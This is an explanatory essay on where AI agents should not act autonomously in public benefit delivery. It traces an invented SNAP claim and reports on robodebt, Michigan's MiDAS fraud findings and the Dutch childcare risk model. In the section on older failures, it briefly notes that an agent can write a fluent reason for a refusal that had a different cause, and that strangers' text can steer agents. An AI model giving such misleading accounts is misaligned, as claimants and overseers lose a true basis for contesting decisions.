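# Where AI agents should not act autonomously in public benefit delivery

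## How a benefit is delivered and what an AI agent could do in the process

Public benefits are the food aid, health cover, unemployment pay and other support that governments give to people who meet conditions set in law. A benefit agency is the public body that runs a benefit scheme. It takes applications, checks them, decides who qualifies, works out the amount, pays it, and keeps checking while payments continue. In the United States, the states do much of this work. They run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the country's main food aid programme, under federal rules detailed enough to follow step by step.

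Agencies have used computers for this work for decades, but AI agents are new. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes steps through software tools as well as producing text. A chatbot can tell a claimant (a person who applies for or receives a benefit) what counts as income, while an agent with the right permissions can open the claimant's file, change the income figure and stop the next payment. StateScoop reported that agents that run multistep tasks without human approval were still rare in state government in March 2026. Vendors' designs are further along. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* (2026) is a blueprint with separate agents for taking applications, determining eligibility, calculating benefits, scoring fraud risk and notifying the claimant, plus one that coordinates them. The blueprint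 has a place for manual approval and sends ambiguous cases to people, but it contains no evidence that the design works.

### Rules programs, risk scores and agents

When a claimant's monthly earnings rise, a fixed rules program compares the new figure with the income limit and returns a benefit amount. People wrote every rule in the program, the same inputs always give the same output, and a programmer can trace a wrong answer to a line of code. However, the program cannot process a handwritten note from an employer.

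A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a case is to have some feature, such as undeclared income. It usually comes from a statistical model trained on past cases. The score has no effect until somebody chooses a cut-off and attaches a consequence to it, such as a phone call or a stopped payment.

An agent chooses its own next step. It can read the employer's note, look up the state's wage records, find that they don't match, write to the claimant and, if the claimant doesn't reply, close the case. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and a second run on the same file may follow different steps.

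Real systems mix the three. An agent can hand the arithmetic to a rules program, which is sensible, or take a risk score as one of its inputs. Microsoft pairs a rules engine with a model that "predicts eligibility based on historical patterns". Such a prediction is out of place in a SNAP decision, because the federal regulation *Certification of Eligible Households* (eCFR) requires states to base eligibility solely on the criteria in the law and the rules, which do not include resemblance to past claimants.

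### One claim from application to appeal

Nadia Brooks is an invented claimant subject to real benefit rules. She works shifts in a warehouse, has two children, and has just lost half her hours.

**Application.** She applies online and needs only a name, an address and a signature to file. The state then has 30 days to process the claim, or 7 if her need is urgent, according to *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP. A rules program can reject an empty field, but an agent could ask her in her own language for whatever is missing and sort urgent claims from ordinary ones. If the agent fails to recognize that her claim is urgent, she may wait about three weeks longer for food.

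**Documents and data checks.** Nadia uploads her payslips. An agent could read them, extract her gross pay and compare it with tax or wage records. If it mistook a fortnightly figure for a weekly one, it would record double her actual income and her claim would fail. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) notes that slightly different income figures on two aid applications can push people out of programmes they qualify for. Some checks also require judgement. If her employer does not respond and no other source exists, an eligibility worker has to decide on a figure using the best available information.

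**Interview.** An eligibility worker must then interview her. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2025) ranks this as the most important step in certification. The interviewer must do more than read the form back, and has to resolve anything incomplete or unclear with the claimant. An agent could prepare the questions and take notes.

**Eligibility determination and calculation.** The eligibility determination is the formal decision on whether Nadia qualifies. Once the facts are settled, calculating the amount is arithmetic, which a rules program does better than a language model. Deciding which facts to use is harder. For example, Nadia's adult brother sleeps on her sofa. If he usually buys and cooks his own food, he counts as a separate household, but if he shares her meals, his wages count with hers. A caseworker, meaning here an agency employee with power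 to decide the claim, could ask about their meals, while an agent could infer the answer from a line in the application.

**Payment.** The money goes onto a card. An agent could issue the payment or, as in Microsoft's design, predict that a transfer will fail and send the money elsewhere. Rerouting would help a claimant whose account has closed, but also a thief who can make an account look closed. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, advises human approval before an agent transfers funds.

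**Reported changes and renewal.** In spring Nadia picks up extra shifts and reports them. An agent could update her file and recalculate her benefit immediately. Most households must also renew their benefits, with another interview at least every 12 months. At renewal, an agent could fill in what the agency already knows and remind her of the date, or it could close her case because a form had not arrived.

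**Fraud checks.** A wage database lists a second employer for her, but that employer's worker is a different N. Brooks. A risk score would move her up the list of cases to review. An agent could gather the records, draft the accusation and freeze the card. SNAP rules do not allow the state to freeze the card on suspicion alone. The state cannot disqualify her for an intentional violation unless a hearing official finds one on clear and convincing evidence, a court finds one, or she signs a waiver of her hearing. A first finding disqualifies her for 12 months, a second for 24 months, and a third permanently. In the meantime, the state can still reduce her benefits through the ordinary process if it has documents showing that she qualifies for less.

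That ordinary route is an **adverse action**, a decision that refuses, reduces, suspends or ends a benefit, or demands money back. eCFR's *Notice of adverse action* normally requires a state to give at least 10 days' notice before reducing or ending SNAP during a certification period. The notice must give the reasons in plain language and explain Nadia's right to a hearing. If she asks for the hearing in time, her benefits continue, but she owes the difference if she loses. A state can skip individual notice in some cases, such as when it determines from "reliable information" that the household has moved out of the area or that everyone in it has died. An agent could decide in a second that a returned envelope or a database match is reliable enough, and Nadia might not find out that her benefits had ended until she tried to pay for groceries.

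**Debt recovery and appeal.** If the agency decides it has paid too much, it claims the money back. An agent could calculate the debt, send the demand and start deductions. Under the State of Connecticut's *Repayment Agreements*, deductions from current SNAP benefits already begin automatically if the household does not respond to the demand within 30 days. Nadia can appeal to a hearing official. An agent could assemble the hearing file or help her write her case.

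### Wrongful denial and overpayment

Two kinds of mistake can occur throughout this process. A wrongful denial is an adverse action against someone who was entitled to the benefit. An overpayment is any amount paid beyond what the claimant was entitled to, whoever caused the mistake.

A wrongful denial harms the claimant immediately. The state must restore benefits lost through its own error, under eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits*, though USDA Food and Nutrition Service guidance generally limits this to the 12 months before somebody reported or discovered the loss. Back payment replaces the money, but too late to feed the children in the month it was missing or to prevent the late rent and the loan that covered it. Losing health cover can cause permanent harm, because a patient cannot make up for missed insulin later. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) links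 mistaken loss of health cover to long-term illness and even death.

The government bears the initial cost of an overpayment and can absorb it, but often seeks to recover the money from the household. SNAP overpayment debts can arise from intentional violations, honest household mistakes or the agency's own errors, and every adult in the household at the time is liable, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Colorado Department of Human Services' *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025) tells staff to raise a claim when benefits are overissued "for any reason", subject to thresholds. In one case before the West Virginia Office of Inspector General, the state demanded $4,465 from a claimant in August 2025 for an agency error, then testified at the hearing that an adjustment could reduce the sum to $535. An AI agent that errs on the generous side can therefore harm claimants, although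 an agency can spread a debt over years, reduce it or cancel it, whereas it cannot undo a month of hunger.

Official statistics count incorrect payments separately from wrongful denials, and the penalties for the two are very different. USDA (2026) announced that SNAP's payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined. States with rates of 6% or above will have to pay 5 to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases starting as early as October 2027. The payment error rate excludes people whom a state wrongly turned away. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that refused every applicant would have an error rate of zero.

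A separate measure covers refusals, terminations and suspensions. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of those cases contained some error in fiscal 2023. The agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the next year's national figure at 43.81%, with states ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.3% in Georgia. A late or unclear notice counts as an error even when the refusal was correct, so FRAC is wrong to read these rates as the share of eligible people wrongly denied. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of the 2023 cases. Those decisions came from the existing mix of staff and software, so an agent would not be replacing a process that works well. But a state that tunes an agent to lower its payment error rate has a large financial reason to tune it towards refusal, and faces no matching charge for the people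 it wrongly refuses.

### Autonomy and the role of a person

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its actions take effect without a person's decision. The agency sets it, mostly through permissions. Whatever its ability, an agent has almost no autonomy if it can only read files and draft suggestions, but it may have a great deal if it has access to the payment system.

There are two basic ways to limit an AI agent's autonomy. Approval before effect means that a named official must agree to an act before it takes effect. Review after effect means that acts take effect at once and a person checks some or all of them later. SNAP already uses review after effect on a large scale. States re-check about 50,000 case files a year and USDA re-checks about half of those, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA* (2026). Sampling can expose a faulty rule or a badly trained office, but it does little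 for Nadia, whose file is probably not in the sample and whose missed month is over before anyone looks. Later review therefore suits acts that an agency can easily undo, such as sending a document to the wrong queue.

A "human in the loop" can do very different jobs. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban distinguish between someone who keeps or changes a finished AI output, someone who uses the output as one aid in reaching a decision, and someone who supplies information and leaves the decision to the AI. The US health department's plan for state and local benefit agencies, HHS (2024), put tools that decide eligibility and tools that recommend decisions to caseworkers in the same top risk tier, since both affect what happens to the claimant. A person's final approval may add little if that person sees only the recommendation.

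An agency must decide which acts in Nadia's case should require a person, and whether that person should make the decision, approve it beforehand or check it afterwards. One setting cannot cover the whole system, because reading her payslip and stopping her food money are different acts even when one agent does both within a minute.

### What older failures can teach about agents

Most of the known disasters in automated welfare involved simple programs. Australia's robodebt scheme issued debts based on averaged income, using arithmetic that could be done in a spreadsheet. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, and thousands of residents had theirs cut. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

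Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban count automated eligibility rules as AI when discussing benefits, though they acknowledge that some people reserve the term for the most sophisticated systems and think such rules raise separate concerns. When automated rules fail, they argue, the harm spreads further than a caseworker's mistake, the cause is harder to find, and claimants have more trouble contesting the result. These problems can arise however sophisticated the software is. An agent connected to the payment system can repeat a mistake across a caseload overnight, and if the agency has cut the staff who used to notice odd cases, nobody will catch them. Agents may also make decisions harder to explain. The Arkansas algorithm had a fixed method that an outsider could eventually work out, as De Liban did, whereas an agent can write a fluent reason for any refusal, even if the refusal had a different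 cause.

The comparison with older programs is weak in other ways too. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer in every similar case, which is devastating but creates a pattern that a lawyer or auditor can find and a programmer can fix in one go. An agent's mistakes may be fewer and more scattered, and so harder to find. Agents can also read a letter explaining an irregular income or ask a question before cutting a payment, which the old programs could not do. That ability might have prevented some past errors. But it also means that agents take in text written by strangers, who can use it to steer them in ways that were not possible with a fixed calculation.

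Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that some systems cause harm by doing what they were meant to do, which is to save money by making benefits harder to get. Better software would not have prevented this harm, and an AI agent given the same purpose would probably be better at it than the old programs were.

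## Raising debts automatically: robodebt in Australia

Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 by comparing their benefit records with their tax records. The scheme's central calculation was unlawful, and many of the debts did not exist. The government eventually had to refund the money and pay compensation. Catherine Holmes investigated how this happened as head of a royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of her findings.

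Under robodebt, the benefit agency adopted a rule that could not prove a debt, and it removed its staff from most cases. Whether a person's approval would have helped depends on which change caused the harm.

### How a discrepancy became a debt

The Department of Human Services (DHS) used software to compare the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that claimants had declared to DHS. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, the comparison identified 866,857 possible overpayments.

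DHS then wrote to each person, gave the employer's figure and told them to explain the difference online. The burden of proof now lay with the claimant, who might need payslips from five years earlier. DHS's own website had advised keeping payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

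If a person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software used income averaging, which spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year, or 26 fortnights. The software also averaged the income of people who logged on and agreed with the figure. Many agreed because they had earned that amount that year, and nobody warned them that DHS would use their answer to raise a debt.

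If a claimant's averaged income was too high for the benefit they had received in a fortnight, DHS treated them as overpaid and demanded the money back, plus a 10% penalty that it called a "recovery fee". It deducted the debt from current claimants' benefits and required former claimants to arrange repayment. Those who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

Australian law sets these benefits by a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings fall. Averaging ignores when the money came in. As an illustration with simplified benefit rules, suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year with no income at all. She may earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 60 cents for each further dollar. She declares everything correctly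 and DHS owes her the full benefit. Averaging gives a different answer:

- Income assigned to each fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.60 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$510
- False debt: A$510 × 13 = A$6,630

The penalty adds A$663. The entire A$6,630 debt comes from one missing date. If her employer had reported the actual dates of the job, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the months of her claim, so it would have found no debt.

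Peter Whiteford, who analysed income averaging for the Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method assumed stable earnings through the year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

### The checks that DHS removed

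DHS had matched tax and benefit data for years before robodebt, using mismatches to decide which cases to investigate. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before DHS could raise a debt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the claimant had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

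DHS removed the safeguards in two steps. In 2015 it ran pilots and a manual version in which staff still handled the cases, but the tax figure was now enough to raise a debt if nobody replied. The online version followed, with a limited release from July 2016 and a full one in September. It covered about 1,000 people in the last part of the limited release, then expanded to 20,000 notifications a week, as many people as DHS officers had previously investigated in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase.

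DHS had reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging, because only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, and letters about old claims went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. By 27 January 2017 DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. The overview in the Tasmanian Times also lists software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody had tested the claimants' screens on users.

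The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a claimant could not easily see that averaging was the problem. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. News reports that summer described a young man's suicide and families receiving demands at Christmas. People who could prove they owed nothing still spent weeks or months finding old records. The Commission concluded that others undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were unable to dispute the debt.

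### Why five years of warnings failed

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme existed. They advised that averaging might not fit a law based on actual fortnightly income. DHS acknowledged in its February 2015 proposal to ministers that the scheme would need a change in legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work on that basis. By 3 March the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. The expected savings were almost the same, and the Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the plan had fundamentally changed.

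The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which robodebt was the main item, which helps to explain the lack of curiosity about whether the scheme was lawful. A lawful version would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years before.

By January 2017 the false debts were front-page news, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, had written to the minister explaining the fault in averaging. DSS then obtained a new internal opinion that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme and asked for the earlier advice. Senior DSS officers handed it over but falsely said that DHS had since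 changed the process by letting people correct the tax data. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticized technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers cited the report against critics for years.

Some claimants appealed and won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled repeatedly that an average could not by itself prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and it did not refer the early rulings to DSS as its own arrangements required. Other claimants could not learn from the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

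Lawyers, tribunal members and welfare groups had all found the fault, so lack of information was a small part of the problem. None of them could stop the scheme, and the people who could had strong reasons to keep it running.

### The Amato case, the class actions and the officials

Two claimants took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised DHS that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view as the lawyers. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged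 data alone.

A class action began the same day. In May 2020, after being told that it was bound to lose part of the case, the government promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the action that November, and the court approved the terms in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government paid A$112 million under the settlement, including legal costs, mainly as interest on money it should never have taken.

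The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation for the harm the scheme had caused, according to Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme also failed to save the government money. The Commission estimated its net cost at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, but this estimate predates the second settlement.

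Findings against individuals took longer. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Renée Leon, who had headed DHS from 2017, had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by delaying advice to the minister about the unlawful use of averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission announced on 11 March 2026 that it had found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people Holmes had referred to it (NACC, 2026). According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the DHS manager Mark Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. The Commission found that the other official, Serena Wilson, had also intentionally misled others. The investigators cleared Morrison of corruption. Michael West's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reported that they also found too little admissible evidence to prove criminal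 offences by Withnell or Wilson.

### What Australia has changed since

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends one legal framework for automated government decisions. It also recommends a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Finally, the report recommends giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and that the agency not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows that.

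The government accepted all the numbered recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, but much of the legislation has not followed. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarizes a consultation that closed in January 2025. The Attorney-General had yet to develop the framework by July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September. It would generally ban automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), and would let people override computer decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, as Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) notes.

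Meanwhile, Parliament has passed a law on the national disability insurance scheme that critics see as a step in the opposite direction. Before it passed, UTS (2026), a Sydney university, published a warning that the bill would let software make even discretionary decisions about disabled people's support. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the law passed in August amid denials about the role of automation.

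The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. The history supports him, since ministers already had criticism of averaging in writing in December 2016 and carried on for almost three years. A published algorithm would only have exposed the practice sooner.

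### What came from the rule and what from the software

A clerk doing the calculation by hand would get the same A$6,630. The false debts came from a decision to treat an average as proof and a failure to reply as agreement, which officials made before anyone built the online system. Officials also chose the penalty and decided to go back five years. Data matching did not require any of this, since DHS had matched the same records for years and used the results to choose which files to investigate.

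Automation let the rule reach many more people and left them with little help. The old process could not have sent 20,000 challenges a week. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that removing the human element at the outset was "a key factor in the harm it did". Software faults also deleted declarations and double-counted wages, which would have harmed people even under a lawful rule.

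The two causes were linked, however. DHS could cut staff only because unlawful averaging let it finish a case without evidence. If it had followed the law, someone would have had to obtain payslips for each doubtful fortnight, and the projected savings would have shrunk.

### Would an official's approval have stopped it?

If DHS had kept the rule but required an official to approve every debt, the official handling the case of the woman in the example would have seen a correct annual total, a period given as the whole financial year, and a claimant who had either not replied or had agreed with the total. He would not have seen that her job ended in December, the fact that would have saved her from the debt. He would have checked that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, found no mistake in the arithmetic, and approved the debt.

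DHS came close to running this experiment. Services Australia, the agency's successor, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as the first of the scheme's four versions (PAYG is the name for the employers' tax data). Staff handled those cases in 2015, but they still raised debts from the tax figure when people did not respond, and their involvement did not stop the full release.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and 928,751 in the next two. About four in five reviews therefore took place after the phase for which the Commission found no meaningful human intervention. By then DHS had hired large numbers of temporary staff because the online system could not handle the work. Many of them were answering enquiries rather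 than approving debts, so this is weak evidence about approval, but it does show that a scheme can employ many people and still produce false debts.

The officers of the earlier system protected claimants better because they had to look for evidence, could demand it from employers, and could close a case without a debt. If such an investigation took three hours, an invented but plausible figure, 20,000 cases a week would need 1,600 full-time officers working 37.5 hours each. At five minutes a case, 45 would be enough. An agency that had promised large savings would be under pressure to choose the five-minute check, and its officers would then mostly be confirming the division.

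An AI agent could change this trade-off by writing to employers, reading payslips and placing each payment in the right fortnight, work that DHS dropped because it was expensive. The agent should be free to do this, and to close a case when the evidence clears the claimant, but it should not demand repayment on its own. An official should approve each debt before it takes effect, and should have to see evidence of actual income for every fortnight in which the agency alleges an overpayment. If that evidence is missing, the official must be able to refuse, whatever the savings target.

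Even a careful official working case by case is poorly placed to judge whether the debt rule is lawful. In 2014, lawyers spotted the problem when they read the proposal, before DHS had sent any letters. An agency therefore needs separate legal approval of the rule before an AI agent applies it to anyone, and must be required to suspend the rule for all claimants when a tribunal rejects it in one case.

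## Fraud findings and stopped payments: Michigan and the Netherlands

Robodebt turned a mismatch between two records into a debt. In Michigan, software turned mismatches into findings of fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. In the Netherlands, a high risk score was enough to stop a family's childcare payments before anyone had looked at the case.

A flag marks a case as worth checking, while a finding is a decision, with legal effect, that the person did something wrong. Both agencies responded to flags with consequences that should follow only from a finding, although the Dutch agency had an official review every case its model selected.

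### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared employers' reports with what claimants had told the agency about their work and earnings. In a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency set.

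When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 14 days to reply if she received letters on paper and 10 if she had chosen electronic ones. If she did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If she replied, certain answers led to the same finding, even when she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from an ordinary overpayment.

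MiDAS usually made these decisions at night, then sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had paid too much, but not for thinking the claimant had lied. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand with interest and had the state and federal tax authorities hand over her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

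Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, had received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer then told the agency that she had quit voluntarily. An examiner opened a fraud case in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo no longer claimed benefits by then, and she admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's emails. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Her failure to reply was not evidence of why she had left her job. The agency collected almost $6,000 from another plaintiff's tax refunds and wages while several of its letters to her came back as undeliverable.

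Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, as robodebt did with annual pay. One notice listed the same wages, $733.45, for every week from early April to late June 2014, and the same weekly overpayment, $362. The overpayments totaled $4,706, and MiDAS added a penalty of $18,824. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal in the case, MiDAS automatically found fraud when someone earned income in a quarter but reported none for any week of it. That rule would cover a person who worked in April, lost the job in May and truthfully reported no income in June.

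### The advice the agency ignored

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading income when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". But it suggested that MiDAS only propose decisions, for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire make clear what the agency suspected and what would happen if the claimant did not reply. The agency instead built a system that could decide alone, and wrote a new questionnaire that left out the facts of the allegation and the warning.

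CSG's proposed review would also have encouraged examiners to agree with the software. They would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with it but not to agree, so agreeing would have been easier when they had a long queue of cases. An agency that has an official approve an AI agent's proposals could easily recreate this imbalance, for instance by requiring a written reason only for rejections.

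Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody listened, according to a 2021 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The director turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor warned her that an automated system could not make a fraud finding, and that each finding required a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegation. The agency replied that it saw no such limit in the federal rules.

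The official who led the collection of overpayments testified that she had no power to stop it. Her staff could not help people who phoned to dispute a finding, and told them to hang up and call customer service.

The agency also had money at stake. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and some observers connected the growth to MiDAS.

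### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 of these cases in 2016 and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. This percentage is the most quoted figure. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

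The agency finished checking the rest a year later. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the results and separates the findings the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
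| All findings decided by computer (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for the computer's decisions because it covers more of them. The totals are somewhat uncertain because the state's case counts changed between announcements, and the 2017 review covered 49,910 people, more than the 40,000 usually cited.

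The error rate was half as high in cases that involved an investigator. The investigator's work may explain part of the difference, but the agency did not assign cases at random. When a claimant never replied, an investigator had little to work with, and the software could close the case by default. Cases in which the claimant sent an explanation or the employer disputed her account probably reached an investigator more often, and they may have involved more real fraud to begin with. Both groups also exclude 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed.

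"Staff involvement" sometimes meant very little. Staff could make fraud findings, but they used the same logic trees as the system, so they reached the same answer when a reply was missing. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the system's log attributed them to "batch", its label for automatic steps. The log also showed the case moving from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

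The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Such a person may owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of four times that amount. In other cases, the agency reversed the finding because it could not get weekly wage figures from the employer. Some of those claimants may have lied, but the state had to prove it.

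By May 2017, partway through its review, the agency had reexamined 14,454 fraud findings in which staff took part and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those roughly 4,950 cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,920 of 9,500, or 20%, so a lawful wage rule would have cut the error rate among cases handled by staff by more than half.

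In another 15% of the reversals, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. An AI agent could detect a returned letter and try calling the claimant before anyone accuses them.

### What the courts decided

In an early federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, Michigan agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

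Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sued officials and contractors for violating due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something away. In 2019 a federal appeals court let that claim proceed, holding that if the allegations were true, officials had violated a clearly established right to a hearing before they ended benefits and seized tax refunds. In 2023, after the evidence had narrowed the case to four people, the same court ruled for two supervisors (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw). None of the four had lost ongoing payments, and the state had sent them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it took their money. No earlier case clearly prohibited that procedure, so the supervisors were immune. The judges did not decide whether the forms themselves were constitutional.

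Plaintiffs in the state courts did better. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if state law offered no other remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

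More than 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers (*Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). That is less than a tenth of those accused. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the class includes only people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to present their side. People who had paid nothing but had a false fraud finding against them for years received no share. The settlement payments arrived about nine years after the agency switched off the automatic findings. The state had separately begun refunding $20.8 million after its own review in 2017.

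### How the Dutch model selected families

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for low-income households and 33.3% for high-income ones. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 it began scoring applications and renewals with a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines.

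The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. Amnesty calls this racial profiling. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of possible fraudsters for two decades and listed some people on the basis of unsubstantiated signals. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a news article reprinted by Against Child Trafficking, reports that being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score and that an audit found a particular focus on people with Turkish or Moroccan nationality.

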